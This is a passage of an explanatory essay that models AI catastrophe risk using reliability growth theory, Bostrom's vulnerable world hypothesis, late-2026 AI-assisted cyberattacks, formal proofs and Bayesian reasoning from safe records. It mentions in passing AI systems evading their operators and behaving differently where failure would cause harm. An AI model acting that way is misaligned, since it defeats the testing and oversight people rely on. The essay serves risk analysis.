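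Still, the length of a task could itself matter, because an agent that works for a week without supervision has more time to obtain passwords, money or computing power than one that stops every ten minutes for approval. Developers can reduce this danger by adding checks, so the hours an agent works between checks may be a better measure of exposure than the length of the task.

### Sotos's model of many capable actors

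A developer can decide how many copies to run and how often to check them, but it has much less influence over other developers and their users, who differ in skill, caution and intentions.

In John Sotos's (2017) simple model of biotechnology, E people are each able to end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, then by the survival formula, the chance of getting through the year is about e^(−EP). Civilisation's mean lifetime is then slightly below 1/(EP), and the median is about 0.7/(EP). If each person had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation in a year, the median would be about 700 years with a thousand such people and about eight months with a million.

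EP is a hazard rate with people in place of deployments. If E and P stay constant, the chance of survival halves with every median lifetime. After 80 such lifetimes, about one in 10^24 civilisations would remain. Sotos offers this as a possible reason we see no signs of other civilisations in space. He considers biotechnology a near-term threat to our own civilisation, even on optimistic assumptions about human psychology.

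The model depends heavily on the actors being independent and on P staying fixed. Sotos allows that machine intelligences might count among the E actors, but a million copies of one AI model are not a million independent actors, for the reasons given above. Nye's point about loaded dice also applies, because one attack might raise P by inspiring imitators or lower it by prompting governments to prevent the next. Sotos also notes that better defences reduce E, because some people who could have ended civilisation no longer can.

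### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without giving P a value. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn could contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things.

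Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from breaking the law, nations cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a halving of global output for more than a decade. Society might recover from that, so devastation can be less severe than catastrophe in the sense used here.

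Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A lone bomber could destroy only a city, but among billions of people, hundreds would be willing to do it. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities might survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Fewer capable people are therefore enough to make the world vulnerable when a single attack can do more harm.

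Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is moving the world towards easy mass destruction, and he warns of the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. Bostrom's remedies would be drastic. He says that a general ability to cope with black balls that individuals could use would require ubiquitous real-time surveillance.

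### Do safety lessons reach everyone?

The hazard per deployment can fall across the world only if lessons spread beyond the developers who learn them. Identical copies help, because a developer that repairs a model running on its own servers can replace every copy at once. It can't do so with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because people can keep using the old version or remove its safeguards. Other developers might not hear of the repair, or might decide that it costs too much.

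A small group that learns nothing can undo much of the benefit of everyone else's learning. Suppose every use of AI starts with a hazard of one in a million, and developers then make 99 percent of uses a thousand times safer while the other 1 percent stays as hazardous as before. The average hazard falls only about 91-fold, and the unchanged 1 percent accounts for 91 percent of the remaining risk. If that group's share of use stays constant, the average can never fall below one in a hundred million, however safe the other uses become, so total risk eventually fails the halving test as use grows.

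Deliberate attackers are harder to stop because they look for systems whose developers have not applied these lessons. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarised an Anthropic report on 832 accounts, about two-thirds of which had used AI to write malware. The firm points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may avoid its monitoring by using open-source models or other providers. Blocking an account may therefore only move the danger elsewhere. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a DNA-synthesis machine. Letting people use an AI model only through its developer's servers is a similar arrangement, but it gives little protection if anyone can download an equally dangerous model.

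### The intrusions of late 2026

Recent cyberattacks give some evidence of how this works in practice, though none came close to a catastrophe. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described them in a November 2026 post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The attackers were using software that security testers had built to find weaknesses with an organisation's permission. They combined it with cheap, capable open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Compared with human attackers, these tools work faster, search more thoroughly, cost little to run and learn instantly from their failures.

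The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Many organisations had not applied these known lessons, but they often escaped harm while attacks were slow and expensive. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key or unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years.

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received fewer than 200 data breach reports a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It received 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). In the first 16 days of October it received 830, about five times September's daily rate. The total from April to mid-October was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year.

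AI's share of this increase is uncertain. *Double Trouble* attributes many of the breaches to attackers with AI tools, but the published totals do not separate these from the rest. The reports are also not all independent, because one attack on a cloud provider can lead to reports from many of its customers. Breaches at such providers rose from fewer than ten a month before the autumn to 52 in November, according to a survey cited in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan*. Counting reports may therefore overstate how many attacks succeeded, even where it accurately reflects how many organisations were hit.

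### Defenders learn too

Defenders can use the same models. In an assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC said that capable open-source models probably make it easier to build tools for defence as well as attack. Futurescot described the agency's plan for "red" AI agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain intrusions in real time. Shared software can also help defenders, since a single repair protects everyone who installs it. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects AI to uncover so many hidden flaws in quick succession that organisations will face a "patch wave". Once organisations install the updates, attackers will have fewer old flaws to exploit.

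For now, officials expect attackers to gain more than defenders. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's November post, said that autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on, Martin reported. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* likewise puts easier attacks in the near term and large improvements in defence later. Current attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

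Defenders who lose some data can study the attack and fix the weakness, so over time they may well catch up. With a technology that could cause a catastrophe, catching up depends on whether a defence is possible and arrives before the first successful attack. Bostrom accepts that protective technology can end a period of vulnerability, but he thinks there may be none against nuclear weapons. If so, safety depends on limiting how many people can obtain them. Only nine states had them 73 years after Hiroshima.

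## How fast can finding and fixing failures lower the risk per deployment?

The most familiar way to make a technology safer is to wait until something goes wrong, find the cause and repair it. Software engineers model this process mathematically using reliability growth theory. They distinguish a *fault*, a defect in a program, from a *failure*, which happens when some input triggers the fault. A program can run for years with a fault that never causes a failure.

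### The Bishop and Bloomfield bound

Suppose a fault triggers at an average rate of r per unit of use, where a unit can be an hour or a task. By the same reasoning as in the survival formula, the chance that it has not triggered after t units is e^(−rt). If engineers repair every fault the first time it triggers, e^(−rt) is also the chance that the fault is still in the program. A fault that is still there causes failures at rate r, and a repaired one causes none. On average, then, the fault contributes

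r × e^(−rt)

to the failure rate after t units of use.

The contribution is small when r is large, because engineers have almost certainly found the fault by then. It is also small when r is tiny, because the fault hardly ever triggers. The contribution is largest at r = 1/t, where the derivative with respect to r, e^(−rt) × (1 − rt), is zero, and its value there is 1/(et). After 1,000 hours of use, for example, the fault that contributes most is one that triggers once in 1,000 hours. It has a 37 percent chance of still being there, and it contributes about 0.00037 failures an hour.

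Each fault contributes at most 1/(et) to a program's expected failure rate, so a program that starts with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et). (N now counts faults, and t takes the place of the cumulative number of deployments.) *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives this bound. To apply it, engineers need to estimate the number of faults, but not how often each one triggers.

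A program that starts with 100 faults will fail on average at most once every 27 hours after 1,000 hours of use and repair. After 10,000 hours it will fail at most once every 272 hours, and after a million hours at most about once every three years. The upper limit on the failure rate falls tenfold each time the total hours of use grow tenfold.

The bound therefore guarantees a very low failure rate only after a great deal of use. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) applies it to a requirement of one failure per billion hours. Even a program with a single fault would need 368 million hours of use, or about 42,000 years, before the bound guaranteed that rate.

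Many users can shorten the wait, because all their hours of use count toward t. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, estimated from typical fault densities that Windows XP, with 35 million lines of code, might have had more than a million faults. For a million faults, the bound guarantees an average of 3,000 hours between failures after 1.1 billion hours of use. A hundred million computers would reach that total in eleven hours, but the guarantee would require Microsoft to hear of every failure and fix its cause immediately. Littlewood notes that Windows did improve from about 300 hours between failures to about 3,000, though over several versions and while it was growing larger and more complex.

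The number of faults is hard to estimate in advance. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from how a program was developed, because the standard's writers had no confidence in the available methods.

### Why large systems stay close to 1/t

N/(et) is a worst case. If a program has one fault, or several that trigger equally often, its expected failure rate falls exponentially and eventually drops well below this bound. Large systems improve more slowly. In *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), Brady, Anderson and Ball tried to explain why the failure rate of large systems falls roughly as k/t, where k is a constant.

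This happens because faults in a large system trigger at very different rates. The table shows the expected number of failures per million tasks from each of six faults in a hypothetical program, where each fault triggers a tenth as often as the one before.

| The fault triggers once in | After 1,000 tasks | After 10,000 tasks | After 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 tasks | 368 | 0.05 | 0 |
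| 10,000 tasks | 90 | 37 | 0 |
| 100,000 tasks | 9.9 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| 1 million tasks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 million tasks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **All six faults** | **470** | **47** | **4.7** |

Once there has been enough use to expose a common fault, its contribution to the failure rate drops sharply, but a rarer fault then causes most of the failures. The total failure rate falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in use.

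If faults lie evenly across the powers of ten, the number with rates between r and r + dr is (k/r)dr. Each contributes r × e^(−rt) to the failure rate, so the r's cancel, and adding up k × e^(−rt) over all rates gives k/t. Brady and colleagues also proved that repair removes the smallest number of faults consistent with the tests a program has passed. They call this a version of Murphy's law because it leaves as many faults as possible for later.

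Their main evidence comes from Ed Adams of IBM, who in 1984 published an analysis of failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used software products. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his figures, which are averaged here over the nine products.

| Average time between failures from one fault | Share of faults | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
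|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two groups with the rarest faults contain 61.6 percent of the faults but cause 2.9 percent of the failures, while the two groups with the most common faults contain 1.4 percent and cause 53.7 percent. Engineers who repair the common faults therefore see a large improvement at first, but are then left with thousands of faults that each cause very few failures.

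The two groups of rarest faults are almost the same size, close to the even spread that produces a 1/t decline. Among the more common faults, each group is about twice as large as the next more common one. Brady and colleagues interpret this as a change in the distribution, from r^(−1.5) at high rates to r^(−1) at low ones. With r^(−1.5), the same calculation gives a failure rate that falls only as 1/√t, a learning exponent of 0.5. On these figures, the failure rate fell more slowly than 1/t at first and approached a 1/t decline later.

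The evidence is old and narrow. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, points out that Adams's data are among the few that record how much people used the software, which IBM knew because it charged by machine usage. A log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, may also fit Adams's data better. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) favour this distribution in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*. They suggest that it arises because a program reaches a given piece of code only after a series of branching decisions, and multiplying the probabilities of many decisions produces an enormous range of rates. For complex software, their bound is two or three times lower than N/(et), but it still falls as 1/t. A log-normal distribution eventually runs short of very rare faults, and the failure rate then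 falls faster than 1/t.

### What happens when use grows

A decline of 1/t is the case b = 1, which narrowly fails the halving test, so the number of failures per year stays the same if use grows exponentially.

If use of the six-fault program grows tenfold a year, it fails about once a year, because each year's growth is just enough to expose the next fault on the list. If a fixed share of failures turn into catastrophes, the yearly risk of catastrophe is also constant.

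This can't continue forever in a system that changes only through fixes, because the faults run out. If each fault causes one failure before engineers remove it, N faults cause at most N failures in total. With 10,000 faults and one failure in a million turning catastrophic, the cumulative hazard over all time is at most 0.01. This bound depends on the number of faults being finite, and new AI models can introduce new ones.

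### Do the assumptions hold for AI?

The theory assumes that somebody notices every failure. This is usually true when a program crashes, but it may not be when an AI system gives a plausible wrong answer or quietly does something its user did not want. Bishop and Bloomfield partly allow for this by showing that if a fault has to cause d failures before engineers correct it, the bound rises to Nd/(et). If people notice only one failure in a hundred, they need about a hundred times as much use to reach the same failure rate, though the rate still falls as 1/t. But if faults that nobody ever notices account for 1 percent of the original failure rate, the rate can never fall below that 1 percent, and total risk grows in proportion to use.

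Repairs also take time, during which use keeps growing. If use grows tenfold a year and a repair takes six months, the current failure rate reflects only lessons from failures found at least six months ago, and it is about three times higher than it would be with instant repairs. The delay multiplies the failure rate by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent.

The third assumption, that repairs add no new faults, was badly wrong for Adams's software. According to Cobb and Mills, he traced each failure to its origin and found that most came from an attempt to fix something else. If each repair adds half a new fault on average, engineers eventually have to repair twice as many faults as they started with, and if each adds one, they never finish. Brady and colleagues are less worried, because developers can rerun automated tests after every change and catch new faults in the parts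 they have already tested.

AI developers rerun tests too, but their repairs are harder to limit to the fault. A programmer can often correct a fault by editing a few lines, whereas an AI developer commonly trains the model further, which changes weights that also affect its other behaviour. A filter on the model's inputs or outputs is a more limited repair, but it leaves the fault in place and blocks only the triggers its designers thought of.

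Finally, the theory assumes that people keep using the system in the same way. Brady and colleagues describe debugging teams that reach the point of diminishing returns and pass the software to another tester, who soon finds several important bugs. The first team had removed the faults that its own habits triggered. When Bishop and Bloomfield ran a program written for the European Space Agency on two mixes of input, some pieces of code ran ten times as often on one mix as on the other. A fault in one of those pieces could therefore cause failures ten times as often if the way people used the program changed.

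This is probably the assumption that AI violates most. People give the same model new kinds of work, connect it to new tools and let it run for longer without supervision. A million hours of answering questions may expose few of the faults that matter when the model controls a bank account. Use should count towards t only when it resembles the dangerous use, so t may be much smaller than total use.

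### Learning without the catastrophe

A more basic problem with the theory is that a fault can cause a catastrophe the first time it triggers, before engineers can repair it. In that case, they can learn only from *precursors*, lesser failures with the same cause.

The total risk from a fault is then the probability that it causes a catastrophe before a precursor reveals it. In the example above, each of 10,000 faults gave a harmless warning in all but one case in a million, and together they added at most 0.01 to the cumulative hazard. If people use the system for long enough, a 10 percent chance that it also has one fault that gives no warning adds 0.1, ten times as much as all the other faults combined. Similarly, Bishop and Bloomfield find that if the expected number of dangerous faults in ordinary software is 0.1, the chance of running without a dangerous failure never drops below 90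 percent, however long the program runs. They add that such a low expected number of faults is difficult to justify with confidence.

A large number of incident reports can therefore be reassuring or irrelevant, depending on their causes. For example, *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (Elvik and Voll, 2014) found about 500 reported incidents for every accident on Norway's railways. The reports included trains that passed a stop signal by a few metres, which could have led to a collision, but also burnt-out light bulbs and badly maintained platforms. Some incidents were unlikely to become major accidents because other safeguards would have stopped them.

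Incident reports rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. Elvik and Voll could not tell whether hazards were increasing, staff were catching more of them, or people had become more willing to report. Accidents per reported incident fell sharply until 2007 and then levelled off, but there were too few accidents to draw a conclusion. AI companies that count blocked requests or user complaints face the same ambiguity.

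Elvik and Voll followed up Amalberti's 2001 argument about almost totally safe transport systems. When accidents become very rare, the few that remain have little in common, so there is less to learn from each. Staff may also come to rely on the safeguards and take less care. Norway's railway record does not clearly confirm that progress stalls. The accident rate per train-kilometre fell by more than 80 percent between 1962 and 2011, and was below the long-term trend in most of the last few years.

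The k/t law describes the slowdown more exactly. It implies as many failures between 1,000 and 2,000 hours of use as between one million and two million. Under steady use, developers therefore get failures to learn from less and less often. Exponential growth in use would hold the rate of these failures constant over time, but the danger would then not fall either.

### Ways to learn faster

Engineers can lower risk faster than 1/t if they remove faults that have not yet caused failures. One way is to redesign a system so that a whole class of fault becomes impossible. For example, a programming language that prevents memory errors eliminates even those that would have appeared only once in 5,000 years.

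Cobb and Mills advocated Cleanroom engineering, in which programmers argue logically that each part of a program is correct before anyone runs it, and separate testers then try it on typical uses. The 63,000-line software for IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter used some of these ideas, and nobody had reported a failure after more than six years and millions of users. Cobb and Mills were promoting the method and chose which projects to list, and a typewriter has a much simpler job than an AI model. Still, the record is far better than repair alone would normally produce.

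A single redesign does not change the long-run result. If it removes 90 percent of the faults, the failure rate drops tenfold, and one year of tenfold growth in use cancels that drop. But if developers could halve the remaining faults every time use grew tenfold, on top of ordinary repair, the learning exponent would rise from 1 to 1.3, and the total risk would be finite.

Deliberate testing before release also exposes faults, and doing it in a contained setting makes it less dangerous than ordinary use. If tests resemble real use, developers can add them to t. Running a fixed number of tests for each real task lowers the risk by a constant factor, but increasing the number of tests faster than use raises the exponent b. To reach b = 1.1, testing would have to grow about 12.6-fold for each tenfold growth in use, which seems affordable for a while. Brady and colleagues add that several testers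 working in parallel find faults more efficiently than the same testers working one after another.

*Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes encouraging evidence from two releases of a large commercial system. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later caused almost no trouble in operation. This was probably because testers had examined those modules thoroughly, though nobody had recorded how much effort went into each.

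Cobb and Mills calculated from Adams's data that testing typical uses extends the time between failures 21 times more effectively than trying to test every path through a program, where most of the effort goes to faults that users will hardly ever meet. Focusing on typical uses may be wrong for preventing catastrophe, however, because a fault that triggers once in 5,000 years could be the one that causes it. Developers of dangerous systems therefore have good reason to search for rare faults directly, by creating the unusual conditions that might trigger them. But they can do so only where a failure would be harmless, and Yudkowsky objects that a system may behave differently where a failure would cause harm.

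AI can also do some of the searching for failures. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes AI as already able to find software bugs easily. The number of human safety researchers is unlikely to grow tenfold a year, but the number of AI systems doing safety research might, since companies can run them on the same growing supply of computers that serves their customers. Whether that raises the learning exponent depends on how much computing power goes to safety and on whether these systems overlook the same faults as the systems they examine.

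### Machine-checked proofs

Engineers can use formal verification to remove faults without first observing any failures. They state a property of a program precisely, write a mathematical proof that the program has it, and have a computer check every step. If the proof covers all possible inputs, it rules out rare faults as firmly as common ones.

In 1990, Cobb and Mills wrote that automated verification could handle only small programs and would remain limited for the foreseeable future. Formally verifying real software continued to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced that Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers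 of generated inputs. Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years, as one would expect if testing leaves behind many faults that each rarely cause a failure.

An AI model that makes mistakes can still produce valid proofs reliably. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the AI must then try again. The checker is a small, verified program, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for proving that vulnerabilities are absent instead of trying to patch them quickly. Galois develops formal methods, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument is consistent with the mathematics of repair.

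The proofs cover much less than all of the software's behaviour. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to 239 specified entry points to the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of a particular type of processor and operating system. They establish that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but it could still calculate the wrong answer. The guarantee does not apply if the real computer differs from the model or an attacker gets in some other way. Checking a proof also doesn't show whether engineers chose the right property to prove.

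That last limitation matters most for AI. Engineers can define exactly what it means for a program never to read outside its own memory, but it is hard to see how anyone would define "never causes a catastrophe" as a property of the billions of numbers in a trained model, since that depends on what people and other machines do with the model's output. For now, proofs look more useful for the ordinary software around a model, including the software that limits which files and networks it can reach.

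## What does a record of survived deployments prove about the next ones?

Engineers lower a system's hazard when they repair a fault. A year of safe operation without repairs leaves the hazard unchanged, but gives people reason to lower their estimate of it. A bridge that has carried a thousand lorries is no stronger than it was before the first one, though drivers can be more confident in it. People call both repair and observation learning, and the two are easy to confuse because both lower the expected risk of the next deployment.

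### The rule of three

Suppose a system has completed n independent deployments without a catastrophe, and each deployment had the same unknown hazard p. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so statisticians put the upper limit on the hazard, with 95 percent confidence, at about 3/n. A thousand safe deployments give a limit of 0.3 percent, and a billion give three in a billion.

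Under this *rule of three*, a hazard above 3/n per deployment would have produced a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. This offers little reassurance about the future, because if the hazard were 3/n, the next n deployments would have a cumulative hazard of 3 and a 95 percent chance of catastrophe.

The limit also depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose twenty AI models have performed a billion tasks without a catastrophe. If tasks fail independently, the hazard per task is probably below three in a billion. But if all copies of a model share its flaws, there may have been only twenty independent trials, which would put the limit at 14 percent per model.

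Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this kind of calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is no higher. Strigini (2021) calculates that this would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles an hour.

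### Laplace's rule of succession

The rule of three doesn't give the probability that the next deployment will be safe. Calculating that requires a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to the possible hazards before we see the record. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow using a uniform prior, which treats every hazard between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

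Under a uniform prior, the chance of surviving n deployments is the average of (1 − p)^n over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of surviving n + m is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a system with n safe deployments behind it will survive m more:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After n safe deployments, the predicted chance of surviving one more is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's *rule of succession*. The chance of surviving another n is about one half, and the chance of surviving another 10n is about one eleventh. These chances are about the same whether n is a thousand or a billion. If cumulative use grows tenfold a year, each year brings nine times as many deployments as all the years before it, so the predicted chance of surviving the year is always about 10 percent.

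The predicted hazards are 1/2 for the first deployment, 1/3 for the second, 1/4 for the third and so on. Their sum grows without limit, as it did for the nuclear risk that fell to a half, a third and a quarter of its first-year level. The estimate falls even though the system never changes, but its learning exponent of 1 narrowly fails the halving test. Any fixed hazard above zero eventually makes catastrophe certain, and a uniform prior gives no probability to a hazard of exactly zero.

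A uniform prior is very pessimistic, since it gives the first deployment a 50 percent chance of ending the world. Some regulatory guidance suggests the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on hazards near 0 and near 1. Under this prior, after n survived deployments, the chance of surviving another n is about 71 percent, and the chance of surviving another 10n is about 30 percent. The predicted hazards are roughly half as large as under the uniform prior, but their sum still diverges.

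### If the hazard might be zero

The prediction changes completely if people give some probability to a hazard of exactly zero. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that the system cannot cause a catastrophe at all, and they spread the other 90 percent uniformly. A harmless system always survives 1,000 deployments. A system drawn from the uniform part does so with a probability of 1 in 1,001. After 1,000 safe deployments, the probability that the hazard is zero is therefore

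0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,001) ≈ 0.991.

The chance of never having a catastrophe is now 99 percent, and the predicted hazards add up to a finite total. If people had initially given zero hazard a probability of only 1 percent, that probability would have risen to 91 percent.

This looks like a lot to learn from surviving 1,000 deployments. Most of it comes from the uniform part of the prior, which puts most of its weight on hazards so high that 1,000 deployments easily rule them out. Suppose instead that the hazard per deployment is either zero, with 10 percent probability, or one in a million. A system with the higher hazard survives 1,000 deployments 99.9 percent of the time, so the record barely distinguishes it from a harmless one. The probability of zero hazard stays at about 10 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten million deployments is about 90 percent.

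Anyone who relies on the possibility of zero hazard therefore needs a reason for it besides the record. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) treats zero hazard as plausible for very simple systems, such as a safety monitor that brakes a factory or mine vehicle when a laser sensor detects an obstacle approaching too fast. Engineers can check such a simple function thoroughly, though they might still misunderstand the danger. The paper doesn't extend this to cars on public roads, which depend heavily on machine learning and meet situations too complicated for a simple rule.

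In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) assume that a machine-learning classifier of images or events has a minimum failure probability above zero. They point out that even the best pedestrian detectors have kept making errors.

An AI model could still have zero hazard if it cannot cause a catastrophe. A model that cannot evade its operators or design a weapon cannot cause a catastrophe by those routes, just as a nuclear explosion turned out to be unable to ignite the atmosphere. This argument works well for weak models, but it stops working as capabilities grow, which is when people most need it. Machine-checked proofs about the software around a model might rule out some further routes.

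The hazard doesn't have to be exactly zero if people care only about a limited period. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini also consider systems whose hazard is small enough to add almost no risk over that period. With exponential growth, the period may be short. A hazard of one in a trillion per task gives a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe over a billion tasks, but if the total grows tenfold each year, it reaches a trillion three years later, and the chance rises to 63 percent.

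### Conservative Bayesian inference

Careful developers sometimes have great confidence in a system that turns out to be dangerous. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much such mistakes matter. Suppose engineers are 99 percent sure that a system's failure probability is at most one in a billion per use, and that if they are wrong it is at most one in a thousand. The probability that the next use fails could then be as high as

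0.99 × 10^(−9) + 0.01 × 10^(−3) ≈ 10^(−5).

That is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1 percent chance that the claim is wrong. Claiming one in a trillion instead would make no noticeable difference. A fallback claim would help more, as Strigini (2025) suggests. Safety analyses often contain evidence for a weaker claim that would hold even if the main one failed. In this example, a reliable fallback of one in 100,000 would reduce the risk a hundredfold.

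This reasoning is an example of *conservative Bayesian inference*. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method, and others later gave it that name. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, and people who cannot justify one often choose a convenient curve that adds assumptions they didn't intend. In the conservative version, they state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic answer.

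Suppose people can defend only a probability P that the hazard is zero. In the worst case, the remaining probability sits on a single hazard that is low enough for the clean record to be unsurprising and high enough to cause a catastrophe soon. If a system with that hazard had a chance x of surviving the record so far, the chance of surviving a further period with k times as many deployments is

(P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × x),

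and the method uses the x that makes this as small as possible. The table applies the formula to the earlier example.

| Prior | Chance of surviving the next 1,000, after 1,000 safe deployments | The next 10,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 10% on zero hazard, the rest uniform | 99.6% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 10% on zero hazard, the worst case for the rest | 48% | 16% | 10% |

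The last two rows start from the same 10 percent. The difference between 99 percent and 10 percent in the final column comes entirely from assumptions about the hazards above zero, and people usually have little evidence for those assumptions. A longer record wouldn't improve the bottom row, because the formula depends only on the size of the next period relative to the record. After a million safe deployments, the figures for the next million and the next ten million would be the same as those in the table.

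### Confidence bootstrapping

A stronger prior makes the guarantees more useful. With a 90 percent prior probability of zero hazard, a clean record gives at least a 94 percent chance of surviving five times as many further deployments. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini use the term *confidence horizon* for the amount of future use that a record supports at a chosen level of confidence. They use it to plan gradual releases through *confidence bootstrapping*, in which modest initial confidence justifies limited use, and more use is justified if that goes well.

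In one of their examples, a company is 80 percent confident that its driverless cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90 percent chance of an accident-free trial. These figures allow three times as much further driving as the cars have already done safely. The company can run one car for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. By then it has 13 car-months of safe driving, which allows another 39 car-months, or about 4.3 months with nine cars.

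A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. In another example, the horizon is five times past use, so a safe two-year trial with five vehicles supports ten more years of the same trial. If a factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above fifteen months. Under steady production, the horizon later lengthens to about 1.45 times the time the fleet has already operated.

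When use grows exponentially, a longer safe record no longer gives a horizon that lasts longer in calendar time. If cumulative use grows tenfold a year, a horizon of five times past use lasts about nine months, whether the safe record is one year long or twenty.

The prior confidence needed also rises with the amount of use in the next stage. For a 95 percent chance of surviving that stage, the prior probability of zero hazard has to be 50 percent if the stage involves a fifth as much use as the record, 82 percent if it involves the same amount, 92 percent if it involves five times as much, and about 95 percent if it involves a hundred times as much. In the last case, the record adds almost nothing to the initial confidence.

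A 5 percent risk at each stage may be acceptable for a car trial, but not for a catastrophe. If people start with only a small doubt that the hazard is zero, say 1 percent, then after a clean record the worst-case risk from a next stage as large as all previous use is about a quarter of that doubt, or 0.25 percent. If the next stage instead makes cumulative use ten times larger, the worst-case risk is about 70 percent of the doubt, or 0.7 percent.

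A gradual release also limits the damage from a flawed car, because the company can stop after the first accident. But it only delays a catastrophe unless developers use the extra time to find the flaw through precursors or other research.

### When the system or its surroundings change

All these calculations assume the hazard stays the same. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini note that for consumer driverless cars this holds only for short periods between upgrades. AI developers also replace their models often, so they need to know how much of an old model's record still applies to the new one.

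Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated this for driverless cars, using RAND's target. If assessors are already 90 percent confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, they need 69 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. That is a quarter of RAND's figure. If they start out only 10 percent confident that the car is that much safer, they need 476 million miles.

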